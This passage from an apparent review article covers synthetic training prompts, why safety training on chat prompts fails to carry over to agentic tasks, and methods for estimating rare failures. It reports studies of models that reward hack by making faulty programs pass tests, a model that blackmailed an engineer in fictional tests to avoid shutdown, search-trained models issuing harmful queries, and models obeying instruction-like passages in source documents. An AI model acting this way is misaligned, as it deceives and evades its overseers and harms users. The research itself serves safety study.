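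Zhao and colleagues used the resulting prompts to train a strong 30-billion-parameter model on its own checked attempts. Its score rose from 87.7% to 92.1% on AIME 2024 and by 6.1 points on a programming benchmark. They also fine-tuned a weaker 7-billion-parameter model on a teacher's solutions to synthetic prompts, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 12.8% to 73.1%. Most of that gain could come from the teacher's reasoning. The prompt writer's objective doesn't include the solver's failures, so to fill a particular gap, a developer has to supply concepts from the area where the solver is weak.

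The drift appeared in a test of SwS in which Liang and colleagues had a single 14-billion-parameter model write, rate and label its own problems. The model rated them more favourably than the separate models had rated theirs, and it solved nearly half of them on every attempt. The average benchmark score rose by only 1.2 points, and accuracy on AIME 2025 over 32 attempts fell by 4.5 points.

### How synthesis fails and how to check for it

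#### Returning to the same material

In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) traced model-written questions about documents to the passages that support their answers. Coverage of the documents grew quickly at first, then levelled off as more of the new questions were about passages already used. Within a single type of instruction, much of the text received either no questions or five or more. Changing the instruction helped only partly, because different instructions often led to the same passages. Layout also affected which passages were used, and adding a banner that called a paragraph the most important passage raised the share of questions about it from 25% to 36%.

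A developer can detect this by recording the source of each prompt, whether a passage, a concept or a failed problem, and plotting the number of different sources against the number of prompts. If the curve flattens while many sources remain unused, the developer should assign each new prompt a specific source. Alimaskina and colleagues found that tying each question to a fixed sentence reduced the bias. SwS could have a similar bias, because it picks the first concept for each new problem in proportion to how often the concept occurs, so rare concepts within a weak region get few problems.

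#### Wrong answers on hard prompts

An overall error rate can look acceptable even when many of the hardest prompts have wrong labels, as in Liang and colleagues' test. An audit should therefore sample each difficulty level separately and check more prompts where the pass rate is lowest. For *MagicBeanStalk*, three strong models checked 150 math problems. All three rejected the problem or its answer in 8% of cases, but a majority confirmed only 80%. The other 12% are uncertain because the judges can also fail on difficult problems.

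SOAR is a partial exception. Only 32.8% of its successful questions had fully correct solutions, yet they helped more than questions from a teacher rewarded for moderate difficulty, 55% of which had correct solutions. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that clear, varied questions matter more than correct answers when a model is stuck. However, the student models saw at most a few hundred synthetic questions, so the result doesn't show that a model could tolerate so many errors in longer training.

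When prompts come from documents, text in those documents can corrupt the answers. Alimaskina and colleagues found that models often obeyed passages that looked like instructions, such as a template for refusing a request. Filtering out such passages beforehand reduced the average compliance rate from 88% to 13%.

#### Narrowing variety

A generator that finds one rewarding kind of prompt may keep writing it. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct ideas in a set. For sets of 128 questions, the untrained teacher scored 34.9 and SOAR's teachers scored 32.0 and 34.7, while teachers rewarded for moderate difficulty scored only 10.8. One of the three teachers trained with that reward produced questions from which students learned almost nothing. *OpenSIR* (2025) also reports that its generator became repetitive without a separate reward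 for diversity.

At the extreme, a generator rewarded for matching a target can copy it. In a theorem-proving experiment, *CompassPlay* showed a generator a theorem and rewarded it for writing new ones with similar gradients. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of the one shown. Multiplying the reward by one minus the share of words the new theorem had in common with the one shown suppressed the copying.

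Variety should be measured after every round, separately for each weak region and on samples of equal size, along with the number of near-copies of the starting problems. Many of the copied theorems differed from the originals only in variable names, so the comparison should standardize names first.

#### Gains on synthetic prompts only

A model can improve steadily on the new prompts while barely changing on the target. Sancaktar and colleagues saw a milder form of this when linked chains raised training success but hardly affected benchmarks. In the running example, suppose the failure rate falls from 60% to 30% on synthetic problems but only from 60% to 57% on hard target prompts. The target risk then falls from 13.6% to 13.0%.

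A developer can detect this only with target prompts that neither the generator nor the training process has used. Retesting the original failures also helps, as long as the untrained model gets fresh attempts at them too, as in the subproblem experiment. A second control should use the same amount of computation on existing prompts. The test set needs enough hard prompts to detect a gain of a few points.

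## Safety behaviour on kinds of task the training prompts leave out

So far, a failure has usually meant a wrong answer, and the prompts too rare in training have usually been hard problems. The same reasoning applies when the failure is harmful behaviour and the training prompts leave out a whole kind of task. An important example is *agentic* tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools such as email or a code editor instead of just replying to a message.

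Suppose 80% of target prompts are chat and 20% are agentic, and a model misbehaves on 10% of each. If safety training on chat prompts removes all the misbehaviour in chat but only 30% of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks, the overall rate falls from 10% to 1.4%. All the remaining misbehaviour is agentic, so a test with only chat prompts would find none.

### The gap between chat and agentic tasks

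A study Anthropic published in November 2025 found a gap of this kind. The study started with models that had learned to *reward hack*, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by making a faulty program pass its tests. These models had also begun to misbehave in broader ways. The researchers then gave them safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts, and tested them on chat-like questions and on agentic tasks, including realistic coding sessions.

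Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that misconduct fell to zero on the chat-like tests, while up to 70% of the earlier misconduct remained on the agentic ones (the misconduct rate itself was lower). Anthropic's researchers had more success changing the prompts used in the original reinforcement learning. Telling the model in those prompts that reward hacking was acceptable reduced the broader misconduct by 75% to 90%, apparently because the model no longer associated hacking with being a bad actor.

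Agentic tasks differ from chat in several ways that could prevent good behaviour from carrying over. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) note that a chat test usually states the ethical problem in a few sentences and offers a choice of answers. An agent may have to notice the same problem among hundreds of emails and files, and can act on it directly. They argue that alignment training has the same weakness as these tests, but consider it an open empirical question how well chat responses predict an agent's behaviour.

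Safe behaviour may also be harder to transfer than the ability to do a task. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple control problem that the best controller can, in many cases, change much more sharply from one task to the next when it must also withstand disturbances. A learner then needs more examples to predict the right behaviour on a new task. In experiments with a simulated quadcopter and a Llama model doing customer-relations work, learners copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on training tasks, but copied the safe teacher much less well on new ones.

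### What more varied training data changed

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of a similar problem in Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about AI systems that misbehave. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

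To test more varied prompts, the researchers modified training environments in which a user makes a harmful request. They kept the request unchanged but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and used more varied system prompts (the instructions that come before a user's message). Mixing these environments with the original ones made the model improve faster on the agentic tests. The paper's introduction calls the reduction in misconduct substantial, but its detailed results describe the improvement as "small but significant".

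The responses had a larger effect. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of agentic scenario:

| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Agentic dilemmas, with responses that avoid misconduct | 15% |
| Agentic dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | 3% |
| The same approach with about three times as much data | 1% |
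| Chat advice to users who face a dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite of the responses | 19% |

Training prompts that closely resembled the test achieved little on their own. The chat advice dataset, which contained no agentic tasks, matched the best agentic dataset with about 1/28 as much text. Safety behaviour can therefore improve on kinds of task the training prompts leave out, if the responses teach something that also applies to those tasks.

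Covering the missing kinds of task with prompts that resemble the test can also make a model look safer than it is. Training on the agentic dilemmas reduced misconduct in similar scenarios but not in a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

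### Safety loss from training a model to search

Training a model for a new ability can also weaken its existing safety behaviour. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search tool. They used ordinary training questions, such as those people type into Google, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. They then tested the models on harmful requests, such as how to launder money, and had a second model score the safety of each search query.

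Without any special prompting, the trained models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. But when the researchers made them begin a response with a search, either by asking them to or by writing the first few words for them, the trained models often searched for exactly what the user had asked and continued with further harmful searches. Their query safety was up to 68.6% lower than the original models' for Qwen and up to 69.6% lower for Llama.

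Much of this comes from the reward, which reinforced queries that closely match the question because they usually help to find the answer. The training questions included no harmful requests, so training did not discourage close matches where they were dangerous. The original models had learned to refuse or to change the subject, for example by searching for the legal consequences of money laundering, but searching immediately gave them no chance to do either.

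The trigger is artificial, although any user could type it. Even without it, the Llama model issued harmful queries for 57.1% of the requests when it searched the web. Yang and colleagues fixed the problem without using harmful training prompts. They identified a direction in the model's internal activity associated with harmful queries and lowered the reward when a query moved the activity in that direction. This restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

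Later training does not always weaken safety this much. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes giving four models extra safety training and then training them to be more helpful. On simulated tasks with tools, 84% of the safety gains remained. The search experiment may have had a larger effect because it rewarded a specific habit that conflicts with refusal.

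### Training as a choice between behaviours

One account of these failures is that a model contains several ways of behaving, and training changes which one it uses. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe such a model as a weighted mixture:

**π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + …**

Each πᵢ is a *conditional policy*, a complete way of responding that may differ between kinds of prompt. The weights w add up to one. If reinforcement learning changes only the weights, the policies with the highest average reward on the training prompts end up with most of the weight, regardless of how they behave on other prompts.

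Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when several policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight gains on the others. The following invented example applies their equations to safety training on chat prompts alone, with a reward of 1 for careful behaviour and 0 for misconduct:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "careful everywhere" | 20% | 17% |
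| Weight on "careful only in chat" | 30% | 82% |
| Weight on "careless everywhere" | 50% | 1% |
| **Misconduct in chat** | **50%** | **1%** |
| **Misconduct in agentic tasks** | **80%** | **83%** |

Chat misconduct almost disappears, while agentic misconduct rises slightly. If the two careful policies had started with 25% each, agentic misconduct would have fallen from 75% to about 50%, but chat tests could not distinguish that case from this one.

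Reweighting the chat prompts would not help, because importance weights can't make up for prompts that never occur in training. The two careful policies behave identically on every chat prompt, so they earn the same average reward however the developer weights those prompts. Training has a sound basis for selecting one policy over the other only if the data distinguishes them. Agentic prompts are the simplest source of such data. Chat responses that are more typical of one policy than the other could also work, which may be how the advice data helped Claude.

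#### What the demonstrations did

Barzdukas and colleagues built this kind of model deliberately. They put a label, A or B, in front of multiple-choice science questions and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The model learned to respond as each character about half the time.

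Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised accuracy on those questions from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model had learned to respond as Alice every time. It had not lost any knowledge, since the questions were identical apart from the label. Training on B had the reverse effect.

The approach also worked with twenty policies, each answering questions with three of six labels. Training on three labels raised accuracy to about 60% on those and reduced it to zero on the rest. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy refused questions dated after its own cutoff. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 taught the model to answer questions from each year in turn, but it still refused every question from 2027. If a developer regularly retrained such a model on recent prompts, it would still refuse questions from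 the following year.

#### How far this applies to ordinary models

These experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The researchers trained the conditional behaviour into the model, marked the kinds of prompt with explicit labels and had the model announce which policy it was using. They relaxed these conditions separately, for instance by replacing the labels with two different question sets, and saw broadly the same pattern. They found it difficult to relax all the conditions at once, and they do not claim that natural failures have the same internal cause.

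The experiments in *Conditional misalignment* are closer to ordinary training, because the conditional behaviour appeared without anyone specifying it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. On standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt included an instruction to format answers like the code in the training data, the rate rose to 22.3%. The misaligned answers were harmful in general ways unrelated to code.

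Fine-tuning on insecure code first and on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards worked better. Only 0.41% misalignment remained under the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt. Both experiments, however, began with deliberately bad data. Together with the Anthropic results, they suggest that ordinary models learn behaviour tied to particular contexts but good behaviour usually transfers in part, which makes the total failures in the Alice and Bob experiment an extreme case.

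### GR-SAP: replacing an undisclosed safety set

A related problem arises when a company fine-tunes someone else's model for its own task. The new training set contains no safety prompts, and the model may become less safe even if all the new data is harmless. Mixing in the original safety data would help, but model developers rarely publish it.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model recreate a substitute, in four steps:

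1. Prompt the model to write requests on safety topics, and then to answer them.
2. Remove requests that are repetitive, off topic, or unusually predictable or garbled.
3. Find unsafe answers with a separate safety model, and rewrite them as safe ones.
4. Fine-tune on 90% task data and 10% synthetic safety data, with about half of the safety examples drawn from the rewritten cases where possible.

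They divide the mismatch between the original and synthetic safety data into two parts:

**total divergence = divergence between the prompts + average divergence between the responses**

The division is exact, but a developer can't calculate either part without the original data. Of the four models tested, only OLMo2 has public safety data. The synthetic prompts scored 0.455 on MAUVE similarity to OLMo2's original prompts, while three public safety datasets averaged 0.293. The synthetic prompts are better substitutes than the public datasets, but they still differ a lot from the originals.

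The researchers fine-tuned each model on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, and measured the share of harmful responses on four safety test sets. These are the averages:

| Safety data in the mixture | OLMo2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis (public) | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails (public) | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
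| The original safety data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

GR-SAP did about as well as the original data on OLMo2 and made every model safer than fine-tuning without safety data did. BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe, so adding prompts on the right topic can reduce safety. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than a point, although Mistral lost 9 points on a test of pronoun understanding and 4 on medical questions.

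For Llama 3, most of the benefit came from rewriting the unsafe answers. After training on the model's unedited requests and answers, 5.91% of responses were harmful, only slightly below the 6.28% without safety data. Discarding the unsafe answers reduced the rate to 4.99%, and rewriting them reduced it to 0.58%. As in the Claude experiments, the prompts helped mainly when they were paired with better responses.

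More synthetic data sometimes made the model less safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics with 10% synthetic data, Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 0.86% of one set of jailbreak prompts, and this rose to 8.07% with 30% synthetic data. The increase doesn't fit the theory in *GR-SAP*, in which no term in the bound on safety loss grows with the share of synthetic data.

All four safety test sets consist of requests to a chat model, so the results show that GR-SAP can preserve safety on kinds of request the original training covered, but not that it can create safe behaviour in agentic tasks. For those tasks, a developer would need to generate prompts that involve tools and sequences of actions, and check what the model does as well as what it writes.

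### Estimating rare failures

Some harmful behaviour is so rare that measuring average risk on a small test set will usually miss it, even if the set has the right mix of tasks. A failure rate of one in a million means about ten failures in ten million uses, but a test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of finding none. If a test of 10,000 prompts finds no failures, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000, and that rate would mean 3,000 failures in ten million uses. Ruling out rates above one in a million at the same confidence level takes about three million tests without a failure.

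#### Rare responses to a known prompt

When the prompt is known and only the response is rare, researchers can make failures more common, measure them, and work backwards to the original rate. *Importance sampling* does this with an altered model that fails more often. Each failure then counts in proportion to

**probability under the original model / probability under the altered model**

If the original model writes a particular harmful response once in a million attempts and the altered model writes it once in a hundred, each occurrence from the altered model counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. This correction applies importance weights to responses, as the earlier one did to prompts, and it has the same weakness. The estimate will usually be too low if the altered model rarely fails in some of the ways the original can.

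In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model to produce the rare event while limiting how far it departs from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The estimates were still rough. With the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

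Another approach extrapolates from higher failure rates. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure how safety fine-tuning changes a model's token probabilities. Reversing that change and continuing past the original model amplifies the failure, making it common. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to write code that compares passwords without leaking information through its running time. At the chosen amplification, it wrote the insecure version in 124 of 1,024 rollouts (12%).

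ALE also calculates how quickly each failed response would become less likely if the amplification were reduced. The average gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, which leads back to the fine-tuned model:

**estimated rate = amplified rate × e^(−slope × distance)**

The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away in this example. With an illustrative slope of 1.5, the estimate would be about 3 in 100,000, and with a slope of 1.7 it would be about 1 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of three. In the tests, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled rollouts, whereas direct measurement could take hundreds of thousands. The method needs the full token probabilities from both versions of the model.

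A third method, from Liu, Didier and colleagues' *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), leaves the model unchanged. It periodically moves the sampling budget towards partial responses that seem, from the model's internal activity, more likely to end in the rare event.

#### Rare kinds of prompt

Failure rates are harder to estimate when the prompts that cause failures are rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search for such prompts often find none for the rarest targets and then estimate the failure rate as zero.

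Developers can also extrapolate from prompts that came close to causing a failure. They give every test prompt a risk score, such as the probability of a harmful response, and fit a line to the highest scores to predict the worst case among many more prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this on real user prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word as the risk score. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

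A forecast can be badly wrong when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on the rare kind, no forecasting method based on the common prompts can make up for the missing data.

Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that its highest risk scores follow the forecast more closely. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training set included the rare kinds of prompt that the smaller test sets usually missed, so a developer using this method still has to know which kinds to include.
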